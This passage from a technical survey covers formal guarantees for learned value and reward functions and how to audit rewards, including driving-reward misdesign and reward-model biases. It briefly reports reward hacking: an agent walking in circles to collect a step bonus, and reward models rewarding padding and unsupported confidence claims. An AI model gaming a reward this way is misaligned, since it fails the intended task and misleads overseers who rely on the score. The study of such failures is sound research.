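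Yarbrough and colleagues point out that their certified regions are typically much larger than those of two rival tools, but the regions guarantee different things. The rival tools certify sets of starting points from which the system converges. Yarbrough and colleagues certify that certain conditions hold inside a region. These conditions guarantee convergence from any set of the form V ≤ c that lies entirely inside the region, because V can't rise and so the system can't leave the set. They don't guarantee convergence from every point in the region. In one test system, x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y, and the region is a box from −10 to 10 in each direction. At the corner (10, 10), x grows at a rate of 90, so the system leaves the box immediately. It eventually returns to 0, but conditions that hold only inside the box can't establish this.

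The proof also applies only to the f that someone wrote down. If the robot arm picks up a heavier load, f changes and the verifier has to run again. A readable function has an advantage here. If the effect of y on x in the example changes from 2 to k, the same calculation shows that V = |x| + 3|y| works for any k between −3 and 3. If V were a network, someone would have to run the verifier for each new k or set it up to check a whole range.

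### Certificates for systems with randomness

If chance affects the system, V may rise after an unlucky step even under a good controller. The conditions therefore concern the expected value of V after each step. A quantity that never rises in expectation is a *supermartingale*. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the usual goal as a *reach-avoid* requirement, which is to reach a target without entering an unsafe state, with at least a given probability p. In 2023, Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues gave these conditions for a certificate:

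- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every start state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is lower by at least a fixed amount ε.

For p = 0.95, V must be at least 20 in every unsafe state. Suppose V starts at 1. Its average never rises, so it stays at or below 1. Because V is never negative, a probability q of reaching an unsafe state would make that average at least 20q, so q is at most 1 in 20. V is also expected to fall by ε at each step, so the system can't continue forever without reaching either the target or an unsafe state. It therefore reaches the target in the remaining cases.

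The standard way to find such a certificate is again to train a network, check it and retrain it on any counterexamples. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) builds the conditions into the training instead of penalising violations and checking afterwards. This new method found certificates for randomly fluctuating systems with three to five dimensions, where an earlier method found none. The new method also trained controllers and certificates together for four systems, including a pendulum that must swing upright despite random disturbances and a limited motor.

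Reinforcement learning often produces a value function, and Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that this function can serve as the certificate, given a suitable reward. They consider requirements of the form "if the system visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often". More complicated requirements can be built from pairs of this kind. A certificate W for such a pair is never negative. It must fall by at least ε on average in states in A but not B, and must not rise on average in states in neither, but it may rise or fall by any amount in B as long as it stays non-negative.

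The reward is 1 in B, and also in states from which the system will never visit A or B again. It is 0 everywhere else. The certificate is then

$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V(s)$$

Suppose a robot walks along a corridor (A) to a charger (B) and stays there, with γ = 0.9. The value is 10 at the charger, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. W is therefore 0, 1 and 1.9 at these positions, and it falls with each step towards the charger.

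The theorem assumes that the policy already meets the requirement with probability 1 and the expected time to reach a rewarded state has an upper limit. A trained value function is therefore only a candidate, and someone still has to check the conditions. This may be difficult when the value function is a neural network. When the robot is a hundred steps from the charger, one step lowers W by only about 0.00003. The network's error can easily be larger than that, and then the check fails even though the policy is fine. The experiments by Abate and colleagues don't address this problem, because they solved for the values directly on small finite grids.

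Each of these certificates belongs to one system, one policy and one requirement. *VeRecycle* is about reclaiming guarantees after the system changes.

### New rewards under the same dynamics

A delivery robot may get new priorities while its surroundings stay the same. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), André Barreto and colleagues show how to reuse policies from earlier tasks in this situation. They assume every task's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, R = w·φ, and only the weights w differ between tasks.

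The *successor features* ψ of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect after taking action a in state s:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi_0 + \gamma\varphi_1 + \gamma^2\varphi_2 + \dots\big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = w\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a)$$

Q is the value of taking action a and then following the policy. Since ψ doesn't depend on the weights, the robot can evaluate an old policy on a new task without further training.

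Suppose the robot has a fast policy, which would now take the main road, and an economical one, which would take the back road. The features are parcels delivered and energy used. The successor features are (8, 6) for the main road under the fast policy and (5, 2) for the back road under the economical policy. If each parcel adds 1 to the reward and each unit of energy subtracts 0.5, the main road scores 8 − 3 = 5 and the back road scores 5 − 1 = 4. If each unit of energy subtracts 1 instead, the scores are 2 and 3.

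*Generalized policy improvement* makes this comparison in every state. It evaluates each action under every old policy and takes the action with the highest value. The robot can therefore follow different old policies in different places. If the values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as each old policy in every state.

Barreto and colleagues also bound how far the combined policy can fall short of the best one for the new task. Suppose the old policies are optimal for weights w₁ to wₙ, and every estimated value is within ε of the truth. Then

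$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varphi_{\max}\,\min_j \|w - w_j\| + \varepsilon\Big)$$

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector. Take γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, exact values, and old policies for the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| New weights | Distance to the nearest old weights | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 14 |

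If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, so a maximum loss of 14 guarantees nothing, though the combined policy may still work well there. Errors in the values of up to ε = 0.1 add 2 to the maximum loss in each row. ε must be at least the largest error over all states and actions, which testing a sample of them can't establish.

The proof doesn't depend on what the features mean, so a neural network can supply them. But the new reward must be a weighted sum of these features. If the robot should now also avoid noise and no weighted sum of the features measures noise, the bound doesn't apply. With readable features, a person could notice the omission before the robot starts work. The guarantee also requires the dynamics to stay the same, unlike the transfer results for inverse reinforcement learning, which cover changes in the dynamics under a fixed reward.

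### New environments from the same distribution

Random samples of the environments a robot will face can support a guarantee even when nobody has an exact model of those environments. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2021), by Anirudha Majumdar, Alec Farid and Anoopkumar Sonar, gives such a guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the error is small with high probability.

Suppose a robot trains in N randomly drawn rooms with different obstacles, and each run has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a crash. Training starts from a probability distribution P₀ over policies, which someone has to fix before seeing the rooms, and produces a new distribution P. On each run, the robot uses a policy drawn from P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training rooms,

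$$C(P) \le \hat C(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here Ĉ is the average cost in the training rooms, C is the expected cost in a new room from the same distribution, and KL measures how far training has moved P away from P₀. Suppose the robot crashes in 10% of its training rooms, the divergence is 10 and δ is 0.01:

| Training rooms | Amount added | Upper limit on the crash rate in new rooms |
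|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.297 | 39.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.097 | 19.7% |
| 4,000 | 0.049 | 14.9% |

The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so the bound can apply to a very large network. But training such a network may move P a long way from P₀. With 1,000 rooms and a divergence of 2,000, the added amount is about 1, which makes the bound useless because the cost can't exceed 1.

A simpler option is to test the finished policy in rooms it never trained in. With 1,000 test rooms, Hoeffding's inequality adds only 0.048 at the same confidence, whatever the divergence. The PAC-Bayes bound doesn't need these extra rooms, and training can minimise it directly.

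Both bounds apply to an average over one distribution of rooms. A robot with a crash rate below 19.7% could still crash every time in rooms with glass doors, if such rooms are rare. Neither bound applies if the robot moves to a building full of glass doors.

### New people

In *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) give each user a separate set of weights over shared features. Reward models for language models usually assume that everyone has the same preferences. A neural network learns the features from many people's comparisons. For a new user, the program keeps these features and fits the weights to a few of the user's comparisons.

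Suppose one response has feature values of (2, 1) and another has (1, 3). A user with weights (1, 0) prefers the first response, by 2 to 1. A user with weights (0.5, 0.5) prefers the second, by 2 to 1.5. The model can represent this second user even if none of the original raters had similar weights.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues derive a PAC bound on the model's error that depends on the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons. For example, suppose 30% of users prefer short answers, and a company collects 10,000 comparisons. If the comparisons come from five randomly chosen raters, there is a 17% chance that none of the five prefers short answers, and asking them more questions can't fix this. If the comparisons come from 500 randomly chosen raters who each answer 20 questions, the share of raters who prefer short answers will very probably be between 26% and 34%.

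In experiments with language models, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues found that their model's advantage over a reward model with one set of preferences grew with the number of raters and with how much the raters disagreed. They also report that their model compares favourably with other ways of adapting to users, including methods that put examples of a user's preferences in a model's input.

As with the rooms, this kind of bound requires random sampling. If all the raters are young professionals, adding more of them doesn't support a guarantee for retired people. The learned features may also omit something that matters to a new user, such as whether an answer respects a religious rule. A person can look for such omissions in a list of named features, but omissions from learned features may only show up as persistent errors for some users.

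### Intervals around reward scores

The bounds so far concern averages. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, attaches an interval to each individual prediction and works with any model. For a reward model, it could work like this:

1. Draw 99 responses at random from the intended source, leave them out of training, and get a trusted human rating for each.
2. Calculate the absolute difference between each rating and the reward model's score.
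3. Sort these errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new response from the same source, report the score plus or minus 0.8. A score of 4.2 becomes an interval from 3.4 to 5.0.

The interval contains the human rating with probability at least 90%. The new response and the 99 others come from the same source, so the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This argument doesn't depend on how the reward model works or how accurate it is. Even a reward model that outputs random numbers gets valid intervals, though they will be too wide to be useful.

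This procedure needs ratings on the same scale as the scores. The usual preference data don't provide them, because comparisons determine only differences between scores. With comparisons, the procedure can instead output a set of possible winners, which includes both responses when the reward model is too uncertain to exclude one. This set contains the true choice at least 90% of the time.

The 90% is also an average over all inputs. If a fifth of the prompts are medical, the intervals could be right for only half of those and for all the others, and the overall rate would still be 90%. Someone who asks only medical questions would then get intervals that are right only half the time.

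If new inputs come from another distribution, even the average guarantee is lost. Suppose 15% of new prompts are in a language that was absent from the 99 examples, and the rest come from the original source. The intervals still cover 90% of the remaining 85%, but they might cover none of the prompts in the new language. Overall coverage could fall to 76.5%, and the drop would not be detectable from the intervals alone.

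Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed reweighting the examples as a partial remedy in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). If medical prompts are twice as common in use as in the examples, each medical example gets twice the weight when the program chooses the width of the interval. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and people would still rate the same responses the same way. It can't help with the new language, because there are no examples to reweight. Training a policy against the reward model causes a similar problem, since the policy may produce responses unlike any in the examples.

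### Neural value functions on larger planning tasks

These guarantees cover quite different changes:

| Method | Main assumption | What is bounded | Change covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural certificate | An exact model of one system and its controller | Whether, or how probably, the system meets its requirement | Other start states in the certified region |
| Successor features | Rewards are weighted sums of shared features, with fixed dynamics | Loss compared with the best policy | New weights |
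| PAC-Bayes | Environments are random draws from one distribution | Average cost | New environments from that distribution |
| Reward features for individual users | Raters and comparisons are representative samples | Error of the reward model | New users from the same population |
| Conformal prediction | Calibration examples and new inputs come from one source | How often the interval misses | New inputs from that source |

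None of these guarantees covers a planning domain, where a value function should work for any number of objects. The proofs for readable functions such as V = 2n + H cover every size. Graph neural networks can take instances of any size as input, but the evidence that they work on larger ones comes from tests.

The networks that Ståhlberg and colleagues trained in 2022 represent each object by a list of 64 numbers. If block D is on block C, a small network takes the lists for D and C as input and sends a message to each block. The program then uses the messages to update every object's list. After 30 rounds, it adds up contributions from all the objects and converts the total into V(s). The same small networks handle every object and every fact of a given kind, so the calculation works for five blocks or fifty.

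They trained the network to satisfy

$$V(s) \ge 1 + \min_{s'} V(s')$$

where s′ ranges over the states that are one action away. This is the descending condition from planning. For comparison, they also trained networks to make the two sides equal, as they are when V is the exact length of the shortest plan. The numbers of larger test instances solved were as follows:

| Domain | Instances | Descending | Descending, no revisits | Exact lengths, no revisits |
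|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Delivery | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Gripper | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Logistics | 28 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Miconic | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Reward | 15 | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| Spanner, with moves in both directions | 41 | 24 | 30 | 24 |
| VisitAll | 14 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 269 | 209 | 243 | 199 |

"No revisits" means that the program prevents the policy from returning to a state it has already visited, so the policy cannot loop. The gap between 209 and 243 shows that the learned values do not always fall along the policy's path. The result for Blocks shows why it helps not to require exact values. Finding shortest plans in this domain is NP-hard, so a compact network is unlikely to compute their lengths for every instance, but simple policies that reach the goal exist.

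In earlier work, Ståhlberg and colleagues trained networks on the lengths of optimal plans for easier goals, such as clearing one block or moving one ball. Short formulas give the exact plan length for these goals. The networks solved all 306 larger test instances, 300 of them with the shortest possible plan.

In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) trained networks to output both a policy and a value function V. The policies solved 87–88% of 220 test instances when they always took the most probable move and avoided revisiting states. A guarantee would again require a proof that V falls at every step until the goal, and the paper doesn't give one for any network. A verifier like the one for Lyapunov functions can't prove this directly, because it checks a region with a fixed number of dimensions, while a planning domain can have any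 number of objects.

Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, measured how a policy's success rate declines as the number of objects grows. For each number of objects, they generated random instances until the estimated success rate was precise enough at a chosen level of confidence. Standard competition test sets have large gaps between sizes, and the average success at each size is mostly 0% or 100%, which hides the gradual decline.

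They also changed how the final network is chosen from those saved during training. The usual method compares the networks on a fixed set of validation instances. Theirs keeps generating larger instances for as long as the network solves enough of them. The largest sizes at which the chosen networks still met a minimum success rate were as follows:

| Domain | Chosen by error on fixed instances | Chosen by success on growing instances |
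|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 56 | 59 |
| Transport | 23 | 67 |
| Gripper | 40 | 74 |
| Logistics | 13 | 29 |
| VisitAll | 64 | 484 |

In each row, both networks come from the same training run, so a small error on one set of instances is weak evidence of how far a network will generalise. The results of Gros and colleagues give a statistical guarantee for each size they tested, but not for the next size up.

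Logic can explain some of the failures. In Logistics, the network must combine facts such as "the package is in the truck" and "the truck is in the city", which requires three variables, one more than these networks can handle. When Ståhlberg and colleagues supplied such combinations as facts, the network solved all 28 instances without revisits, up from 17, but where plan lengths could be compared, its plans were more than five times as long as necessary.

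In the standard Spanner domain, the policies trained by Ståhlberg and colleagues failed on instances with more spanners or nuts than in training, even though this type of network can express what is needed. When they replaced the learned values with exact ones during training, the policy solved all the test instances. They suggest that the original training didn't sample enough dead ends.

For the task of clearing a block, the network can be compared directly with V = 2n + H. Ståhlberg and colleagues tested whether weighted sums of the network's internal numbers could recover n and H. On the larger test instances, the total error for the two features was only 0.16, so the network had learned something very close to them. But information travels only one link per round, so a network with 30 rounds can't measure the height of a much taller tower. Ståhlberg and colleagues warn that the policy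 may then fail even at this simple task. The tests had at most 17 objects, too few to reveal the problem. The feature n has no such limit, because its definition covers the whole chain of blocks to the top.

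## What an audit must check, for learned and for hand-designed features

Most learned functions give an auditor much less to read than the definition of n. Before anyone relies on a reward or value function, an auditor needs answers to five questions:

1. Does each feature match its name?
2. Do the weights express the intended trade-offs?
3. Does anything outside the named features affect the score?
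4. Does the function hold where nobody trained or tested it?
5. What does a policy optimised against it do?

An auditor can answer the third question for a hand-designed function by reading the code. The other four are harder to answer, and many published hand-designed rewards fail at least one of them.

### Driving rewards that rate a crash above staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to their authors. They propose eight sanity checks for reward functions. The simplest is to compare the total rewards for two drives that people would all rank in the same order. The car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination in one, and stays parked in the other.

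Nine of the ten reward functions could be tested this way, and seven gave the crash the higher total. This happens when the rewards for progress outweigh the collision penalty. For example, if each kilometre adds 1 and a collision subtracts 3, a crash halfway along a 10 km route totals 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked totals 0.

The other two rewards rank the drives correctly but tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this tolerance, Knox and colleagues find the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

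$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose the collision penalty in the example is 20. A successful trip earns 10 and a crash earns 5 − 20 = −15, so p is 0.6, and a policy that crashes on four trips out of ten scores the same as a parked car. That policy completes 1.5 trips per crash, so it drives 15 + 5 = 20 km per crash. The penalty would have to be 100,000 to raise this threshold to 100,000 km per crash.

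Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States do. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, but neither point explains a gap that large.

Knox and colleagues argue that the definition of the task should contain the true penalty, even if a designer wants a lower one to help training. An agent that still drives badly could respond to a high penalty by never moving, so training can start with a smaller penalty that increases to the true value as the driving improves.

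They also found that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded behaviour that the designers expected to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Potential shaping would avoid such side effects. However, none of the eight closely studied papers that used these rewards separated them from the true reward or discussed whether they preserve the best policy.

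### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Many designers train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and repeat. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports that 92% of 24 surveyed experts had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The experiments drew on 5,196 such functions.

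Some reward functions that trained good agents at one discount rate or learning rate trained bad ones at another, and the functions' rankings were largely uncorrelated across settings. A successful training run is therefore evidence that a reward works with one algorithm and its settings, but the same reward may fail with a different algorithm.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for this task. Of these experts, 68% overfitted the reward to their other choices, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time.

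For example, suppose an expert assigns a reward of 1 per step for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. The order looks right, but if the food and water are six steps apart, these rewards favor an agent that never eats. An agent that does the task properly eats for about ten steps, walks to the water while hungry and thirsty, and walks back while only hungry. It earns about 10 + 0 + 4.8 = 14.8 over 22 steps, or 0.67 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.72 per step.

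### Does each feature match its name?

Even a precisely defined feature can miss what its designer cares about. Knox and colleagues tried to define "progress to the destination" as the share of the route completed. Under this definition, a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Most passengers would prefer the second service. An auditor can find this fault by working through examples, without any data.

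Features like those in planning are computed directly from their definitions. The feature |boarded| counts the passengers on board, so its name can mislead only if the domain description is wrong. In a neural network, a feature's name doesn't determine what it computes. If the network learned a score such as honesty from labels, an auditor has to test it for concept leakage. If someone named the feature once training was finished, as with autoencoder features and the rubrics that ARGO finds, the auditor also has to test whether the description predicts the feature's behaviour on new texts.

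Many hand-designed features need such tests too. For example, a driving reward might use the distance to the nearest pedestrian, which depends on a neural network finding the pedestrian in a camera image.

### Do the weights express the intended trade-offs?

A designer who adds up features with different units has to decide how much one is worth in terms of another. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, lost time or prison, and Knox and colleagues found no obvious way to combine these into one number. Overlapping features can also distort the weights. A reward that includes both a collision penalty and the car's repair costs counts damage to the car twice.

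Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every weight in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so reducing someone's risk of death by one in a million would be worth $11.60. An auditor can compare such a weight with the values governments use in other decisions.

Auditors can also compare the reward with people's choices. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between distributions of trajectories. According to the paper, the metric can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

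The checks of Knox and colleagues can also be applied to learned rewards. Suppose that, for one question, a reward model gives 3 to the correct answer, 1 to "I don't know" and −1 to a confident wrong answer. Guessing then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A hospital might want a much higher threshold.

The numbers in a learned reward can be hard to read because potential shaping can disguise a simple reward. Suppose the learned rewards for three steps along a corridor are 2, 3 and −4. With no discounting, these are equivalent to a reward of 1 for reaching the end, although the −4 makes the last step look like a mistake. Shaping with a potential of −2 after the first step, −5 after the second and 0 at the start and end changes the rewards to 0, 0 and 1 and keeps all policies ranked in the same order.

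Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, automate this simplification. They represent the potential Φ by a neural network, or by a table in small grids, and train it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big|$$

so that as many rewards as possible are close to zero. Another version minimises the change in reward from one step to the next. The method only needs to evaluate R, so it works for any learned reward.

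Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on hand-designed rewards in a 10 × 10 grid. They added complicated shaping terms, and the method recovered something close to the original reward. Rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations remained noisy and hard to understand in the grid. In Mountain Car, a standard control task, the simplified rewards were easier to read but still noisy. The method produced clean results from shaped copies of the true reward in the same task, so Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably shows real errors in the learned rewards.

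### A finite test of the weights

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an auditor can sometimes prove that the weights are good enough. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a robot aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under the person's reward. They assume that the robot acts optimally under its own reward and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features.

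Let w′ be the robot's weights, and let ψ(s, a) be the successor features of a policy that is optimal under the person's reward. Whenever action a is optimal for the person in state s and action b is not, the test requires

$$w' \cdot \big(\psi(s,a) - \psi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

If every such inequality holds, every policy that is best for the robot's reward is also best for the person's. Many of the inequalities are redundant, and a standard optimisation method removes them. The inequalities must be strict, because a reward of zero everywhere would pass a test that used ≥ and could still lead to any policy.

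One of their examples is an island where a robot should reach a green square without entering the water. The person's reward is 50 for the green square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each water square. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut through one water square or a detour that adds three white squares in place of the water. Ignoring discounting, the detour is better if

$$3\,w'_{\text{white}} - w'_{\text{water}} > 0$$

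The person's weights give −3 + 50 = 47. A robot with weights of −1 and −10 gets −3 + 10 = 7, so it passes although its weight for water is far from the person's. A robot with weights of −1 and −2 gets −3 + 2 = −1 and fails. The test therefore checks whether the robot makes the right decisions and ignores differences in the weights that don't affect those decisions.

The auditor can run the test without seeing the weights. With k features, the auditor can calculate the weights from k reward values, provided the states are suitable. The auditor can also ask which of two paths the robot prefers. On the island, two such comparisons are enough. One checks that the robot prefers finishing to visiting more white squares, and the other checks that it prefers crossing white squares to crossing water.

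Watching the robot's actions gives weaker evidence. A robot that chooses at random between a good and a bad action may happen to choose the good one during the test. Brown and colleagues therefore offer only heuristics for tests that rely on watching actions.

People usually can't write down their own reward, so the auditor has to build the test from their choices. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot study with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy. The method depends on the person and the robot using the same features. Brown and colleagues point out that a neural network can supply these features, but then the auditor must show that the features capture what the person cares about.

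### Does anything outside the named features affect the score?

Only the terms in the code can affect a hand-coded reward, but if a term is missing, whatever it would have measured has no effect on the score. A car rewarded for progress but not for comfort may accelerate and brake hard. Knox and colleagues treat a missing attribute as a warning sign and recommend listing the outcomes that matter to everyone the car affects.

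The auditor also needs the rest of the task description. Suppose a driving task gives a reward of −1 per minute and −5 for a crash, which ends the episode. If there is no reward for arriving, a car 20 minutes from its destination gets −20 by driving there and −5 by crashing immediately. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward, discount rate, termination conditions and time step.

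With a neural reward model, any property of the text can affect the score, so auditors have to search for unwanted influences. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched all the one-token answers to one question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had ten open reward models, including ArmoRM with its 19 named attributes, score every token in their vocabularies, which contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the underlying language model.

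The reward models differed considerably, even when they came from the same developer. In the smallest model, variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" scored between about 4.1 and 4.6. Words for murderers and rapists scored near the bottom, but so did "pathologist" and "blacks", both at −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31.

Christian and colleagues found three general patterns:

- More frequent tokens scored too highly.
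- The reward models made finer distinctions among positive words than among negative ones. A negatively worded prompt reversed this, much as the framing of a question affects people's judgements.
- The reward models systematically devalued references to identity groups, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews".

They suggest that the low scores for identity groups may come from training against harmful responses. The training data could contain many hostile texts that mention these groups, and the reward model may have learned to penalise the mention itself. Average accuracy on ordinary response pairs could easily hide this.

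The search covers every one-token response, but these are unlike most of what a reward model scores in use. A complete search of two-token responses would need at least 16 billion scores, so Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to look for high- and low-scoring longer responses. Such a method can find faults, but it can't show that it has found them all.

He et al. instead use RewardExplainer to look for influences in ordinary responses. The model first learns from GPT-4o's examples how to explain preferences, then trains on pairs of reasons in which one passed the rewriting tests and the other failed.

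They applied it to 50 response pairs that a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B had scored, and identified six behaviours that the model may reward without good reason:

- padding an answer with more words
- using formal or technical language
- repeating details from the user's question
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- sounding more decisive
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

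In the example of the last behaviour, an answer about a model's expected accuracy includes an added claim of "80–90% confidence" that nothing in the question supports. Someone reading quickly could mistake this for careful calibration.

To reduce these biases, He and colleagues added the behaviours to rejected responses and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Average accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, was as follows:

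| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork V2 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data also produced more than half of each gain, so the explanations account for about 3 points at most. On a second bias benchmark, the targeted data did better by about 5, 4 and 0.3 points. These results suggest that at least some of the six behaviours influenced the scores. They don't show that the list is complete, since it came from 50 pairs and from edits that language models could carry out.

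### Does the function hold where nobody trained or tested it?

A designer can only write reward terms for situations they anticipate. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose reward depends on terrain type and whose designer never considered lava. When the robot encounters some, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless output, the reward takes an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into the lava.

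Auditors can search for such situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes new test environments to the designer, who then revises the reward. In simulated driving, this led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing those that looked most difficult. In one of the most useful environments, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, a failure that testing only in heavy traffic would have missed.

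A learned reward that passes a test in one environment may fail in another, even when the test is a proof. The robot with weights of −1 and −10 makes the right choice when the detour adds three white squares. On a larger island where the detour adds 20, the robot's inequality gives −20 + 10 = −10, so the robot goes through the water. With the person's weights, the result is −20 + 50 = 30, so the detour is still better. If the auditor knows all the environments in advance, Brown and colleagues suggest combining the inequalities from every environment into one test.

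They also prove that two questions can be enough to audit a robot across infinitely many environments that share the same states and true reward, even if the actions, dynamics and discount rates differ. For each question, the auditor builds a special environment and observes the robot's entire optimal policy there. This result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's impossibility theorem, which concerns behaviour under one given set of dynamics. An auditor with a real robot can rarely build arbitrary environments, so the two-question result is mainly of theoretical interest.

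Jenner and Gleave's method requires similar care. In the earlier example with actions a and b, the shaped reward gave −2 for taking a and 3 for leaving X, and it failed when the destinations swapped. Adding a potential of 3 at X changes these rewards to 1 and 0 on the original transitions, which matches the true reward. But the simplified reward still gives −2 for taking a when a leads to Y. An auditor who sees only transitions from the training environment would therefore approve a reward that fails under the new dynamics. In their grid experiments, Jenner and Gleave avoid this problem by evaluating every possible transition, but in Mountain Car they can only use a sample.

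### What does a policy optimised against it do?

Sometimes even a one-line reward has a fault that only shows up in training. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a reward that a language model wrote for DoorKey, a grid task where an agent must find a key and open a door. The reward included a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect the bonus, and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The bonus is easy to understand, but its effect depends on how many steps the agent can take and how large the other rewards are.

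A high total reward with a low success rate is a clear warning, provided the auditor measures success separately. For subtler cases, Knox and colleagues recommend editing a recorded run just enough to remove an unwanted behaviour, then scoring both versions with the reward function. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. They saw no disastrous loopholes in the driving papers, but suspect that trial and error had already removed the obvious ones.

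Simplifying a reward to make it readable can create loopholes. Suppose the true reward subtracts 1 for each minute of delay and 1 for each hard braking, and a designer drops the braking term. A policy that saves one minute by braking hard three times gains 1 under the simplified reward but loses 2 under the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that many natural simplifications allow this kind of failure. It concludes that people should treat learned rewards as aids to training, not as specifications to optimise.

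A high test score for a neural reward model doesn't limit the regret once training shifts the distribution of responses, so the auditor has to train policies and have people judge the results without seeing the reward. Experiments by Booth and colleagues suggest doing this with more than one algorithm. Jenner and Gleave also warn that a simplified reward may not predict what an agent learns from the original, because shaping can make training easier or harder even though the best policy stays the same.

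### A learned heuristic beside a hand-written one

Planning allows a direct comparison, because Francès and colleagues both wrote and learned heuristics for some of the same domains. Adding up the complexities of the features gives these totals:

| Domain | Hand-written | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 32 | 20 |
| Gripper | 28 | 18 |
| VisitAll | 10 | 8 |

The comparison somewhat favours the learned heuristics. In all three domains, the hand-written heuristic uses at least one feature that exceeds the learning program's complexity limit, so the program couldn't have chosen that feature.

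The simpler formulas can take longer to understand. For Spanner, the learned heuristic counts the empty cells behind the agent, whereas a person naturally thinks of the distance to the gate. In a one-way corridor, this count also measures progress, but a reader has to work out why. Presumably a cell that still contains a spanner doesn't count, in which case the feature would also discourage the agent from leaving a spanner behind.

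A familiar formula is not necessarily safer than a learned one. The hand-written Gripper heuristic looks sensible but fails when five robots share a room with the last ball. An auditor needs a proof whether the heuristic was written by hand or learned.

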